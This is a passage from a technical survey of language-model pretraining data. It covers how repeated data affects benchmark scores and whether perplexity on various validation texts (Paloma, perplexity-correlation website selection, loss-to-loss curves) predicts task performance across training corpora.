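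Task scores also seem to decline gradually with repetition. Muennighoff and colleagues tested 4.2-billion-parameter models on 19 tasks and found no significant loss up to about four passes, but a decline after that. Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, trained 12.6-billion-parameter models on 252 billion tokens of DCLM. The average over 22 tasks, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.550 after one pass, 0.532 after five and 0.489 after ten. Doubling the weight decay, which keeps weights small, raised the five-pass and ten-pass averages to 0.539 and 0.523. With suitable weight decay, ten passes over DCLM beat one pass over the corpus it was filtered from, which is ten times larger. In other experiments, Fang and colleagues found that the diminishing returns from repetition were harder to see in task accuracy than in perplexity on C4.

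Repetition can nevertheless damage few-shot ability more than it worsens perplexity. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained models on mostly unique text plus a small subset repeated many times. They measured how well the models could copy a passage that appeared several times in the prompt, a skill that supports learning from examples. When repeats made up 3% of training tokens, the most harmful number of repeats raised general test loss as much as making the model 1.15 times smaller would, while the damage to copying was equivalent to making it up to 3 times smaller.

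In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026), repeated documents made up 10% of the training tokens. The damage to a 344-million-parameter model was greatest when those documents were repeated about 155 times. The model then did only as well as one trained on unique text with two-thirds of the compute. This may be relevant to the Blog result, but the Korean experiment used only five or six passes, and it repeated a whole corpus rather than a small subset.

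The same number of passes can also raise loss more on some corpora than on others. When Chai and Xiong trained small models for 16 passes over each of seven sources, loss on code ended 0.16 bits per byte above its minimum, while loss on books did not rise. They found that repetition did more harm on text with more predictable word frequencies. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, found instead that domains with lower loss could be repeated more, with an optimum of about five repeats for mathematics and fewer for Wikipedia, code and medical text. They mixed the repeated text with fresh web pages, which may explain the difference. Data quality may matter too. *MiniMax-01* (2025), a technical report on a large language model, reports that performance fell after more than two passes over low-quality data, while high-quality data could be used for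 four passes without a drop.

Cutting the Korean Blog corpus from 150 to 27 billion tokens raised its perplexity by 13 points, whereas cutting Cafe from 82.5 to 27 billion lowered Cafe's by 1. The size-matched comparison therefore made Blog look worse relative to Cafe than it would have with all the available text.

Small experiments can mislead when they repeat data more or less often than the planned training run will. Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026), in *Repetition Mismatch*, looked for the best mixture of web text and WikiText for a 1.17-billion-parameter model. A pilot with a sixteenth of the planned tokens repeated WikiText too rarely, and its estimate of the best share of web text was off by 85 percentage points. When they also cut WikiText to a sixteenth, so that it repeated as often as in the full run, the error fell to 10 points. Similarly, in the Korean results, Comments was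 8 points ahead of Blog on KorQuAD with 27 billion unique tokens each, but Blog was 36 points ahead with up to 150 billion tokens of each source.

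## Which text to measure perplexity on

In the Pile experiment, the ranking of the two web corpora changed with the test text, and the Korean team judged five corpora by one validation set that mixed seven sources. Two later projects studied the choice of text directly. For Paloma, Magnusson and colleagues ranked six models trained on different corpora by their perplexity on many kinds of text, then compared the rankings with scores on eight tasks. Hardly any of the texts gave a ranking that agreed reliably with the scores on any task. Thrush, Potts and Hashimoto (2024), in *Improving Pretraining Data Using Perplexity Correlations*, searched thousands of websites for those where a model's loss best predicts its benchmark scores. They found strong agreement, but among models that differed in much more than their training data.

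### Six corpora under five controls

Magnusson and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model from scratch on about 150 billion tokens from each of the six Paloma corpora. Three of the corpora, C4, mC4 and RefinedWeb, consist entirely of Common Crawl pages. The other three, The Pile, RedPajama and Dolma, add sources such as books, academic papers, code and Wikipedia.

The test text comes from 16 sources, which contain 546 domains. These include 167 academic fields and subfields, 100 subreddits, 100 programming languages, 99 websites and 49 Wikipedia topics. Five of the 16 sources are held-out samples of the training corpora. The Pile is the only training corpus without a sample in the benchmark, because access restrictions prevented the team from redistributing its text.

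The team used five controls to make the perplexities comparable. The first was decontamination, the removal of training documents that contain test text. They put the test paragraphs into a Bloom filter, a compact index for checking whether an item belongs to a set, and looked up every training paragraph of at least 13 words. If any paragraph matched, they removed the whole document. This removed 2.75% of the documents in the Pile, 0.73% of those in RefinedWeb, and no more than 0.1% of those in any other corpus. Without this step, copies of test text would probably have lowered perplexity most for models trained on the Pile.

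Decontamination has limits. It tends to remove long documents that people often quote, such as Martin Luther King's "I Have a Dream" speech. The team did not apply it to code, because code consists of short lines that recur everywhere. It also leaves in similar documents from the same sources, as in the Pile experiment.

The second control was the order of the training data. Models train on fixed-length sequences that may each join several documents, so keeping the same order requires the same tokenizer, sequence length and random seed. This control helps most when researchers compare models trained on one corpus, since different corpora contain different documents.

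The third was the size of the test samples. The team aimed for at least 100,000 tokens from each domain, because sampling in proportion to size would have left some domains with very little text. To see how much text they needed, they drew repeated samples from C4 and measured the perplexity of Pythia 1.4B, a public model, on each one. With 4 million tokens per sample, the mean perplexity was about 16.1 and the standard deviation was 0.11. With 40 million tokens, the standard deviation was 0.03.

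The fourth control was a single vocabulary for all six models. For the fifth, input format, Magnusson and colleagues scored each document separately. Many training programs instead join test documents end to end to fill the model's input, which cuts documents at arbitrary points and lets one document serve as context for the next. In a preliminary check on an early checkpoint of Pythia 1.4B, perplexity was 42.6 (standard deviation 0.3) on separate documents and 92 (standard deviation 17) on joined documents.

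The team used two kinds of hardware with slightly different batch sizes, so the Dolma and RefinedWeb models still processed about 3% more tokens than the other four. The RedPajama model's last checkpoint came soon after a spike in its training loss, and its perplexity on several sources jumped at that checkpoint. All six runs also stopped halfway through a learning-rate schedule designed for 300 billion tokens. Models usually improve as the learning rate falls towards the end of training, so the comparison is between partly trained models. Each corpus had only one run, so there is no measure of seed noise.

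### One missing format, and a few common tokens

The three models trained only on Common Crawl had the highest overall perplexity, but that result depends on the test set. Most of its domains come from outside Common Crawl, and each contributes about the same amount of text, so the average favours corpora with varied sources. A test set made mostly of web pages would have been more favourable to the Common Crawl models.

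A single domain can also distort an average. The C4 model had a perplexity of 391,171 on the arXiv papers in RedPajama, far worse than the roughly 50,000 that guessing uniformly over the vocabulary would give. On Dolma's academic papers, which overlap with arXiv in content, the same model had a perplexity of only 14.

The two collections format their papers differently. RedPajama's arXiv text contains a lot of LaTeX, while C4's filters are meant to keep only natural language. Magnusson and colleagues suggest that the C4 model had seen too little LaTeX to predict it. Its very high perplexity therefore reflects its limited exposure to LaTeX and is almost no evidence about its knowledge of physics or mathematics. The other two Common Crawl models also had very high perplexities on Max, a programming language for music (21,652 for the RefinedWeb model and 1,409 for the mC4 model).

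The effect of such a domain depends on how researchers combine the results from each domain. RedPajama's test text has seven domains of equal size. Suppose a model has a perplexity of 15 on six of them and 391,171 on the seventh, while a rival has 20 on all seven.

| Way of combining the seven domains | First model | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the seven perplexities | about 55,900 | 20 |
| Perplexity of the pooled text | about 64 | 20 |
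| Domains with the lower perplexity | 6 | 1 |

The first model has lower perplexity on six of the seven domains but higher perplexity on both averages. Pooling the text reduces this distortion but does not remove it, because the losses are averaged before being converted to perplexity. Averaging perplexities within each source, as the team did for one of its analyses, gives an outlier far more weight.

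These gaps don't always close with more training. Between about 20 billion and 150 billion tokens, the C4 model got worse on 65 domains and the mC4 model on 43. The gaps between models trained on more varied corpora were much steadier, apart from the RedPajama model's jump at the end. For varied corpora, a short training run may be enough to predict which will have the lower perplexity later, but predicting which will do better on tasks is harder.

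Perplexity also depends heavily on a small part of the vocabulary. When Magnusson and colleagues added up the loss of Pythia-7B on the 99 websites, 5% of vocabulary entries accounted for roughly half of the total, and they found similar results with other models and sources. These entries are common tokens, which the model predicts well on average, but they occur so often that their small losses add up.

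Predictions of rare words can improve or worsen with little effect on perplexity. Pythia-7B had a lower perplexity than Pythia-1B on every domain, yet Pythia-1B was better at predicting between 8.5% and 32.1% of vocabulary entries, depending on the source, and most of these were rare. Similarly, one corpus might give a slightly lower perplexity by improving predictions of common words, while a model trained on another might learn more of the names and technical terms that a benchmark covers. The Pythia comparison did not test this between corpora.

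### Sixteen texts against eight tasks

The team ranked the six models by perplexity on each of the 16 sources and by score on each of eight tasks, then calculated a Spearman correlation for each of the 128 source-task pairs. The correlations use the raw values, so a negative correlation means that models with lower perplexity tended to score higher. The table shows eight of the sources and four of the tasks, including BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about short passages) and SciQ (science questions).

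| Test text | HellaSwag | ARC-Challenge | BoolQ | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | −0.77 | 0.38 | 0.60 | −0.23 |
| 99 websites from C4 | −0.83 | 0.23 | 0.66 | −0.32 |
| RefinedWeb | −0.14 | −0.55 | 0.94 | −0.46 |
| RedPajama | 0.94 | −0.52 | −0.20 | −0.17 |
| WikiText | 0.83 | −0.67 | 0.09 | −0.41 |
| Wikipedia by topic | 0.77 | −0.78 | 0.20 | −0.17 |
| Academic papers | 0.71 | −0.46 | 0.14 | −0.49 |
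| 100 subreddits | 0.20 | −0.23 | 0.54 | −0.67 |

Ranking models by perplexity on C4 gives an order fairly close to their HellaSwag ranking, but perplexity on RedPajama gives almost the reverse order. This may be because five of RedPajama's seven domains are arXiv papers, books, code, Stack Exchange posts and Wikipedia, where models trained only on web pages are at a disadvantage. HellaSwag tests everyday knowledge, which web pages cover well. If the web-only models scored well on HellaSwag but had poor perplexity on RedPajama, the two rankings would tend to be reversed. ARC-Challenge rankings, by contrast, agree with perplexity on Wikipedia and disagree with perplexity on C4.

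Six models are too few to conclude that researchers should use C4 to predict HellaSwag and Wikipedia to predict ARC-Challenge. Six items have 720 possible orders, and only 24 of them give a correlation of 0.886 or more in either direction, so two unrelated rankings agree or disagree that strongly 3.3% of the time. For the next lower possible correlation, 0.829, the probability is 5.8%, which is above the usual 5% significance threshold.

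Only two of the 128 correlations reach 0.886 in magnitude, whereas about four would be expected to by chance if perplexity and task scores were unrelated. Perplexity on RedPajama and HellaSwag scores correlate at 0.94, as do perplexity on RefinedWeb and BoolQ scores. Both correlations are in the wrong direction, with higher perplexity going with higher scores. Of the 128 correlations, 71 are negative and 57 are positive.

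The 16 sources are also not independent tests. Dolma, 4chan and a collection of masculinist forums have identical correlations with all eight tasks, presumably because they put the six models in the same order. When the rankings by perplexity are this similar, a chance ordering of the models on one task can give most of the sources correlations of the same sign. On SciQ, 15 of the 16 sources agree with the task scores, and on BoolQ 15 disagree.

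Each task's ranking of the six models was unstable. The team found an average correlation of only 0.513 between a task's rankings at successive checkpoints, about 20 billion tokens apart. This limits how well any predictor could do. If the true ranking stayed the same and the errors at the two checkpoints were independent, even a perfect measure of the true ranking would correlate with the ranking at one checkpoint at only about √0.513, or 0.72.

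The task scores were too noisy to reveal a good predictor, so the experiment can't show that perplexity fails to predict them. A researcher who looked at only one text and one task could have reached almost any conclusion from these results. Magnusson and colleagues advise against finding the domains that correlate with a favourite task and then optimising for them, and they call for experiments with more corpora and larger models.

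### Choosing websites by correlation

Thrush and colleagues did something close to this, using far more models. They took 90 public models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a website that ranked openly available models, and compared their losses with their benchmark scores. They wanted to select training data without the expense of methods such as RegMix, which train small models on many different data mixtures. The procedure has five steps:

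1. Measure each model's bits per byte on 25 pages from each of 9,841 websites.
2. On each website, rank the 90 models from the lowest bits per byte to the highest.
3. For each pair of models, take the rank of the one with the higher error on the target benchmark, subtract the rank of the other, and add up the results.
4. Sort the websites by this total. Starting from the top, take all the text from each website once until there are enough tokens.
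5. Train a simple classifier to distinguish the selected websites from the rest, and use it to choose individual pages.

The third step gives each website *j* a coefficient

$$\gamma_j = \sum_{k \neq l} \operatorname{sign}(y_k - y_l)\,(r_{kj} - r_{lj}),$$

where $y_k$ is the benchmark error of model *k* and $r_{kj}$ is its rank on the website. Suppose three models have errors of 30%, 40% and 50%. If they rank first, second and third on website A, the differences for the three pairs are 1, 2 and 1, which add up to 4. If they rank third, first and second on website B, the differences are −2, −1 and 1, which add up to −2. (The formula counts each pair in both orders, so it gives 8 and −4.) The procedure would choose website A, where models with lower loss also make fewer errors.

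Using ranks instead of raw losses protects the estimate from outliers. A loss as extreme as the C4 model's on arXiv text would only put that model last. The team had tried estimators that used the raw values and found them brittle.

The method has a theoretical justification. Thrush and colleagues assume that a model's benchmark error rises with a weighted sum of its losses on all the websites:

$$y_i = f\Bigl(\sum_j \theta_j x_{ij} + \varepsilon_i\Bigr),$$

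where $x_{ij}$ is the loss of model *i* on website *j*, $\theta_j$ is the website's weight, $\varepsilon_i$ is noise and *f* is an unknown increasing function. If no weight is negative, a developer can sample training text from each website in proportion to its weight. The average training loss is then the same weighted sum, up to a constant, so lowering it also lowers the expected benchmark error.

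The remaining problem is to find the weights. The team proves that sorting websites by the expected value of $\gamma_j$ gives the same order as sorting them by $\theta_j$, provided that losses on different websites are independent and normally distributed. Real losses are not independent, since a model that predicts one English website well usually predicts others well too. The team also found that a few patterns, including language and overall predictability, accounted for much of the variation. The proof therefore makes the estimator plausible, but training experiments are needed to show whether it works.

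### Training on the selected text

In the first experiments, the team trained models of 160 million parameters on 3.2 billion tokens, using the same training settings for every selection method. They used eight benchmarks: ARC-Easy, PIQA, SciQ, English LAMBADA, and LAMBADA translated into four other languages. The table gives each method's average rank, where lower is better. The strongest existing method was DCLM's classifier, trained to recognise text resembling instruction answers and explanatory Reddit posts.

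| Selection method | Average rank |
|---|---|
| DCLM's classifier, with the language chosen for each task | 1.375 |
| Perplexity correlations | 1.750 |
| DCLM's classifier, all languages | 3.250 |
| DCLM's classifier, English only | 3.750 |
| No selection | 3.750 |
| Language filter only | 4.000 |
| DSIR | 4.500 |

Half of the benchmarks are in languages other than English, so choosing text in the right language matters a great deal. The perplexity correlations method selected much of the relevant text without a specified target language. It also outperformed DSIR, which matches short word sequences, on all eight benchmarks.

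The team then trained models of 410 million parameters on 8.2 billion tokens. One model made about two and a half passes over the 3.2 billion tokens the team had already selected, while the comparison model could draw on 8.2 billion tokens of unselected text without repeats. The selected text still gave better results on seven of the eight benchmarks.

For the largest experiments, Thrush and colleagues published their plan before training any models on the new data. They trained models with up to 1.4 billion parameters on up to 28.8 billion tokens and used the average score on 22 benchmarks as the target. Their method beat DCLM's classifier when selecting from raw web text, and its advantage grew with model size. It gave no benefit when selecting from a pool that had already been extensively filtered.

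The coefficients help explain the difference. In the raw pool they ranged from −0.07 to 0.32, so loss on some websites predicted benchmark scores poorly or not at all. In the filtered pool they ranged from 0.23 to 0.33, and the vast majority were above 0.29. Once filtering removes the least informative pages, the choice among the remaining websites seems to matter much less.

The websites where perplexity correlates most strongly with a benchmark score do not always resemble the benchmark. For LAMBADA, whose passages come from novels, the top ten include several personal blogs, Google Books and a site about modern novels. For PIQA, which tests everyday physical knowledge, they include the sites of a children's hospital, an eye clinic and two pharmacies, which would have been hard to guess from the questions.

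### Ninety assorted models and six matched ones

The correlations come from a set of models very different from Paloma's. The 90 models range from about 33 million to 9 billion parameters and differ in architecture, tokenizer, training data and amount of training. Many are partly trained checkpoints from a single run. Pooling such different models can produce a strong correlation even if loss is a poor guide to the choice of corpus.

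A simple baseline shows how large this effect is. Thrush and colleagues predicted how models would rank on each benchmark from their average loss over all the websites, and compared this with a prediction from the selected websites. They tested both on models left out of the fitting. The table shows the percentage of variance each explained.

| Benchmark | Average loss on all websites | Loss on selected websites |
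|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 86.1 | 89.1 |
| PIQA | 86.3 | 89.7 |
| SciQ | 75.0 | 78.1 |
| LAMBADA | 91.3 | 92.6 |

Selecting websites adds only one to three points. The improvement is statistically significant across all eight benchmarks combined, but within the margin of error for any single one. Most of the predictive power comes from general differences between stronger and weaker models, which a size-matched comparison is designed to remove. When Schaeffer and Koyejo reanalyzed two loss measures and removed the effect of model size, almost no correlation remained.

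The method worked well for models with unusual architectures, such as Mamba, and for the smallest and largest models. It worked less well for models with unusual training data, including the Phi family, which was trained partly on text written by other language models. This is a serious weakness for comparing corpora, because the models being compared differ in their training data.

The training experiments are better evidence because they hold model size and training tokens equal. They show that websites where loss tracks benchmark scores make good training text. But the team did not rank its newly trained models by perplexity on those websites, so the experiments don't show that the corpus with the lower perplexity there also gives the higher scores. Developers who used the websites both to choose training data and to test the result would also bring back the advantage a corpus gets from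 sharing sources with the test text.

### Word frequencies as a guide

Perplexity on a text may also predict task scores because the text uses the same words as the task. Kim and colleagues (2026) found that models pretrained on corpora in which a benchmark's words were more common had higher accuracy on that benchmark. The results in Paloma fit this finding, since C4 was the closest match to HellaSwag in word frequencies and perplexity on C4 agreed with HellaSwag scores.

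All four corpora in the study contained nearly every word in the benchmarks, but the frequency of those words varied, so missing words do not explain the difference. The relationship also held in the team's small training runs on random samples of each corpus.

Copies of benchmark questions in the training data could produce the same result, so the team searched samples of each corpus for runs of 13 words from the benchmarks. For nine of the 12 benchmarks, fewer than 0.3% of questions had a match in any corpus. The other three had the most matches in FineWeb-Edu: 11.3% for BoolQ, 4.9% for SciQ and 1.4% for MMLU. Contamination might explain part of FineWeb-Edu's lead on SciQ and MMLU. It probably doesn't explain the results on SWAG and SocialIQA, two tests of everyday reasoning, where the closer corpus still did better even though there were almost no matches.

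Selecting documents for lower cross-entropy, meaning a closer match to the benchmarks' words, helped less in FineWeb-Edu than in DCLM. FineWeb-Edu's creators had already filtered it for educational text. The next table compares three ways of choosing training text from FineWeb-Edu for 1.34-billion-parameter models, each trained on 70 billion tokens.

| Selection from FineWeb-Edu | Cross-entropy with seven target tasks (bits) | Accuracy on the targets | Accuracy on four other tasks |
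|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 11.32 | 59.12% | 42.60% |
| DSIR | 11.20 | 60.15% | 41.14% |
| Lowest cross-entropy | 10.93 | 61.85% | 43.40% |

Selecting by cross-entropy raised accuracy on the target tasks by 2.7 points. Accuracy on the other four tasks changed by 0.8 points, less than the variation between training seeds. A corpus can therefore rank higher because its vocabulary suits the chosen benchmarks, without making the model better in general. Similarly, perplexity on text that resembles a benchmark may predict scores on that benchmark well but be a poor guide to performance on other tasks.

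Pooling is a problem here too, because the team combined the word frequencies of the seven target tasks, and HellaSwag and SWAG contain so much text that they supplied most of the words. Selections from DCLM and FineWeb-Edu with the same combined cross-entropy could therefore differ in average accuracy, which counts all seven tasks equally. When the team measured each task separately, the corpus with the lower cross-entropy gave higher accuracy on six of the seven tasks, and the two corpora tied on SciQ.

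Word frequencies are a limited guide because they contain no information about grammar, word order or which facts appear together. In tests by Kim and colleagues, they did not correctly rank the corpora on a grammar benchmark, an arithmetic benchmark or a set of everyday questions in languages other than English.

An earlier study, *Data Similarity is Not Enough to Explain Language Model Performance* (Yauney, Reif and Mimno, 2023), seems to contradict the link between similarity and performance. The team tested whether models trained on the Pile and C4 do better on multiple-choice tasks that resemble their training data. They measured the similarity between each corpus and a varied set of tasks using word sequences, embeddings and perplexity. None of these measures had a statistically significant correlation with task scores after they corrected for the number of tests. For Pythia-6.9B, the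 correlation between scores and the perplexity of the questions was only 0.09.

Kim and colleagues compared corpora on a fixed benchmark, while Yauney and colleagues used a fixed model to compare benchmarks, some of which are harder than others. When Yauney and colleagues held the task constant by translating it into several languages, performance did rise with similarity to the mostly English training data.

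They also showed that the same text can be used for an easy task and an almost impossible one. Pythia-6.9B could often classify English posts by which of two online forums they came from. When the task was to classify the posts as written before or after noon, its accuracy fell to chance, although the posts were just as similar to the training data.

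## Why equal loss can mean unequal ability

A better choice of test text helps only if models with the same perplexity on that text have similar abilities. They usually do if they were trained on the same corpus, but often don't if they were trained on different ones. Researchers study this by plotting many models' performance on a task against their loss on a general text. If the models from two corpora fall on a single curve, with performance improving as loss falls, the corpus with the lower loss is also better for that task. If each corpus has its own curve, the corpus with the lower loss may be worse for the task.

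### Fitting a curve from loss to accuracy

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on C4, RedPajama and RefinedWeb. As loss on held-out C4 text fell, the average error on 17 tasks fell along an exponential curve. Written for accuracy instead of error, the curve is

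$$\text{accuracy} = a\,e^{cx} + b,$$

where *x* is the validation loss. The constant *b* is the accuracy that the curve approaches when loss is very high. The other two, a positive *a* and a negative *c*, set how much accuracy rises as loss falls. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so the same curve can also be written as *a* × perplexity^*c* + *b*. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, give the exponential form and call *x* validation perplexity, but the formula they cite from Gadre and colleagues has the loss in the exponent.

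To fit the curve, researchers record the loss and accuracy of several models trained on the same corpus, then choose the three constants that minimize the sum of the squared differences between the curve and the measured scores. Gadre and colleagues used six models with up to 1.4 billion parameters to predict the average error of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. For RedPajama, the prediction was within 0.05% of the true value, but it was 10.6% off when they left the 1.4-billion-parameter model out of the fit. With three constants and so few points, one model can change the curve a great deal.

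Predictions for single tasks were much less accurate. The predicted error on HellaSwag was off by 26% to 82%, depending on the training corpus.

Gadre and colleagues claim only that perplexity predicts average performance among models trained on the same data. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) criticises such research for relating task scores to compute without addressing the training data, which can change the scores even when compute is equal.

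### Translating losses between corpora

Accuracy can stay at the level of guessing while a model improves, so many researchers replace it with the model's loss on the correct answers. They can then draw loss-to-loss curves, which relate loss on one text to loss on another text or on a benchmark's answers. Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, found that these curves follow a shifted power law:

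$$L_y \approx K\,(L_x - E_x)^{\kappa} + E_y.$$

*E*ₓ and *E*ᵧ are irreducible losses, the levels each loss would approach with unlimited parameters and training data. The team first estimated them by fitting how each loss falls as models grow and train on more tokens, then fitted *K* and *κ*. For each of six corpora, which ranged from English web pages to pure code, the experiments used 88 models of 20 million to 1.7 billion parameters.

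The same formula covers three kinds of comparison:

| Comparison | Horizontal axis | Vertical axis |
|---|---|---|
| Train-to-train | Model trained on corpus A, loss on A | Model trained on corpus B, loss on B |
| Train-to-test | Model trained on corpus A, loss on A | The same model, loss on another text or on a task's answers |
| Test-to-test | Model trained on corpus A, loss on a task's answers | Model trained on corpus B, loss on the same answers |

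In the rows that compare two corpora, each point pairs two models with the same number of parameters and training tokens.

Train-to-train curves save compute, but they don't show which corpus is better, because each model's loss is measured on a different kind of text. Brandfonbrener and colleagues considered a developer who has trained 88 models on one corpus but can train only eight on a new one. They used eight pairs of models, one trained on each corpus, to translate the old corpus's scaling law, the formula for how loss falls with model size and data, into one for the new corpus. The translated law explained about 99% of the variation in loss across all 88 models that they had trained on the new corpus, while a law fitted to the eight new models alone explained between 45% and 98%.

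Test-to-test curves are more useful for choosing a corpus, because both models answer the same questions. The team used models trained on FineWeb-Edu and eight small runs on each new corpus to predict the answer loss of 3.3-billion-parameter models trained on the new corpora. The average error on HellaSwag was 1.2%, compared with 9.2% from assuming that a new corpus would give the same loss as FineWeb-Edu. But on the humanities questions in MMLU, the test-to-test curve did worse than that assumption, with an error of 23.1% compared with 11.0%. Losses on tasks other than HellaSwag were noisy, and the noise affects both axes of a test-to-test curve.

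Train-to-test curves show how far progress on the training corpus carries over to other text. For models trained on FineWeb, which contains little or no code, each further improvement on web text brought a smaller improvement on code. Brandfonbrener and colleagues also extended the curves to the point where loss on the training corpus reaches its estimated minimum. Even there, a model's loss on another corpus could be substantially higher than that of a model trained directly on that corpus, so more training on the original corpus would not close the gap.

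### Which changes move the curve

All of those models used one architecture and one training recipe. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) tested which parts of the setup determine where a curve lies. The study used more than 6,000 checkpoints, some from public models, with 200 to 800 for a typical setup. For each checkpoint, it measured loss on held-out text from five corpora and on the correct answers of ten benchmarks, including HellaSwag, PIQA, MMLU and both ARC sets.

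The team plotted each checkpoint's average loss on the benchmark answers against its loss on FineWeb-Edu, so the checkpoints from one setup traced a curve as training proceeded. They then changed one factor and retrained from scratch. If the new checkpoints fell on the old curve, the factor had no effect on the relationship between the two losses, even if it made training faster or slower. When they varied the data, tokenizer or architecture, they compared only models that matched on the other two.

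| Factor | What the team compared | Effect on the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | FineWeb-Edu, C4 and a version of the Pile without copyrighted text | Substantial |
| Tokenizer | Vocabularies of about 128,000 and 50,000 tokens, and variants of the smaller one | Moderate |
| Architecture | Llama, GPT and Mamba | Limited |
| Model size | Different depths and widths, from 59 to 420 million parameters | Negligible |
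| Context length | 1,024, 2,048 and 3,076 tokens | Negligible |
| Optimiser settings | Two learning-rate schedules, two learning rates and two weight decays | Negligible |

The small effect of architecture is surprising because Mamba works very differently from Llama and GPT. Those two are transformers, which use attention to look back at earlier tokens, while Mamba compresses earlier text into a running state. Yet Llama and Mamba models trained on the same data had almost the same curve. The only data change that did not shift the curve was removing duplicates from the Pile, which probably left the mix of text much the same.

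Training a larger model, or training for longer, on the same corpus moves the result along a single curve relating loss on FineWeb-Edu to loss on benchmark answers. Changing the corpus moves it to a different curve, so models with the same loss on FineWeb-Edu can have quite different losses on the benchmark answers.

Part of the shift may come from using loss on FineWeb-Edu text as the horizontal axis, since this favours the models trained on FineWeb-Edu. The team still found separate curves when they used loss on C4 instead, but C4 text favours the models trained on C4 in the same way. The experiment doesn't show how much of the shift would remain on a text unrelated to all the training corpora.

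Some of the tokenizer's effect may only reflect differences in how many tokens each tokenizer splits a text into. But Mayilvahanan and colleagues also saw a shift between two nearly identical GPT-2 tokenizers that differ in how they handle the special tokens at the start and end of a text.

The paper describes the shifts in words but gives no single measure of their size, and the vertical axis shows answer loss, not accuracy. A Mamba model followed a smooth curve on ARC-Challenge but never did better than guessing. Since answer loss and accuracy can diverge, two models on the same curve could still differ in accuracy.

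### An invented example

Suppose researchers train the same model on equal amounts of corpora A and B and test both on multiple-choice questions with four options. All the numbers here are invented. Each corpus has its own curve, with *x* as the loss on a shared validation text:

$$\text{accuracy}_A = 4e^{-x} + 0.25, \qquad \text{accuracy}_B = 3e^{-x} + 0.25.$$

The constant 0.25 is the accuracy of random guessing. Since *e*⁻ˣ is 1 divided by the perplexity, the scores are easy to work out.

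| | Corpus A | Corpus B |
|---|---|---|
| Final perplexity | 16 | 15 |
| Final loss (nats per token) | 2.77 | 2.71 |
| Accuracy | 4/16 + 0.25 = 50% | 3/15 + 0.25 = 45% |
| Accuracy at a perplexity of 16 | 50% | 44% |

The model trained on corpus B has a lower perplexity than the model trained on corpus A but scores 5 percentage points lower. Using corpus A's curve to predict the score of a model with a perplexity of 15 would give 52%, which is 7 points too high for the model trained on corpus B.

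Corpus B would need a perplexity of 12 to reach 50%. When two curves share the constants *b* and *c*, the corpus with the lower curve matches the other only if its loss is lower by

$$\Delta x = \frac{1}{|c|}\ln\frac{a_A}{a_B}.$$

A large enough lead in perplexity can still identify the better corpus. Here the required lead is ln(4/3), or 0.29 nats per token, but the actual difference is only 0.06. The required lead depends on both curves, and finding those requires task scores from models trained on each corpus.

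### When a new validation text reverses the order

The position of a curve depends on the validation text as well as the training corpus. Lourie, Hu and Cho showed this with Gadre and colleagues' results for models trained on C4 and RedPajama. They plotted the results once using loss on C4 and once using loss on Paloma's collection of 100 programming languages. The tasks were HellaSwag and CoQA, in which models answer a series of questions about a passage.

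| Task | Loss measured on C4 | Loss measured on code |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Both corpora on the same curve | C4 appears much better |
| CoQA | RedPajama appears better | C4 appears better |

A corpus "appears better" here if its models score higher at the same validation loss. Both columns use the same models and task scores, and only the models' positions along the horizontal axis differ.

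The likely reason is that C4's filters remove most code, so a C4 model has a higher loss on code than a RedPajama model of equal overall ability. A C4 model that matches a RedPajama model's loss on code is therefore stronger overall. It scores higher on questions about a passage, which makes C4 look like the better corpus for that task.

This effect swaps the ranks of whole series of models, unlike the noisy rank correlations in Paloma, where six models gave little evidence about any one pairing of text and task.

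Lourie, Hu and Cho also sorted the 46 tasks that Gadre and colleagues had tested by how scores changed as loss fell. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of the tasks, or 39%. On the other 28, scores dropped, rose and then fell (or the reverse), jumped suddenly, varied too much to show a clear curve, or had no trend.

This count doesn't contradict the accurate predictions for the 17-task average. Gadre and colleagues chose those tasks because at least one model with 154 million parameters scored 10 or more points above chance on each. This excluded many tasks that were too hard for small models, and averaging cancels some of the noise in the rest. The 39% figure applies to one group of models and one list of tasks, and could be higher with larger models or easier tasks.

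The curve relating loss to a task's score can also change with the details of the experiment. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared an earlier set of models with those from DataDecide, a later project with 25 corpora, on ten shared tasks, using loss on C4 for both sets. Three tasks showed clearly different trends. CommonsenseQA scores rose smoothly in DataDecide but not in the earlier experiments, which offered fewer answer choices. BoolQ showed a trend in the earlier models, whose losses covered a wider range, but the range in DataDecide was too narrow for one to appear. A smooth curve in one experiment is therefore weak evidence that another team will find the same curve, even with the same task and validation text.

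### Equal perplexity with the data held fixed

An unpredictable curve relating loss to ability is less of a problem for researchers who want to improve the model and not the data. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, rely on what they call the perplexity-capability correspondence, which holds that models trained on the same data have the same abilities if they have the same perplexity. Researchers don't need to know the curve's shape in advance, provided all the models share it. If one architecture reaches every loss with less compute than another, it also reaches the corresponding abilities with less compute.

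The team used this reasoning to compare two versions of the transformer, one with normalisation layers before each main step and one with them after. These layers keep the numbers inside the network at a stable scale. The team trained hundreds of models with about 4 to 134 million parameters on FineWeb-Edu, using many combinations of training settings. On several tasks, such as ARC-Easy, accuracy followed the same trend against pretraining loss in both versions, so the team could compare the architectures by loss alone. They concluded that normalising before each step works better as models grow.

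They recommend checking in every new experiment that loss corresponds to task performance, since scoring a few tasks takes much less compute than pretraining. The tasks must be easy enough for small models to show progress. On harder tasks, all the models would score near chance, so they would seem to follow the same curve of performance against loss even if their abilities differed.

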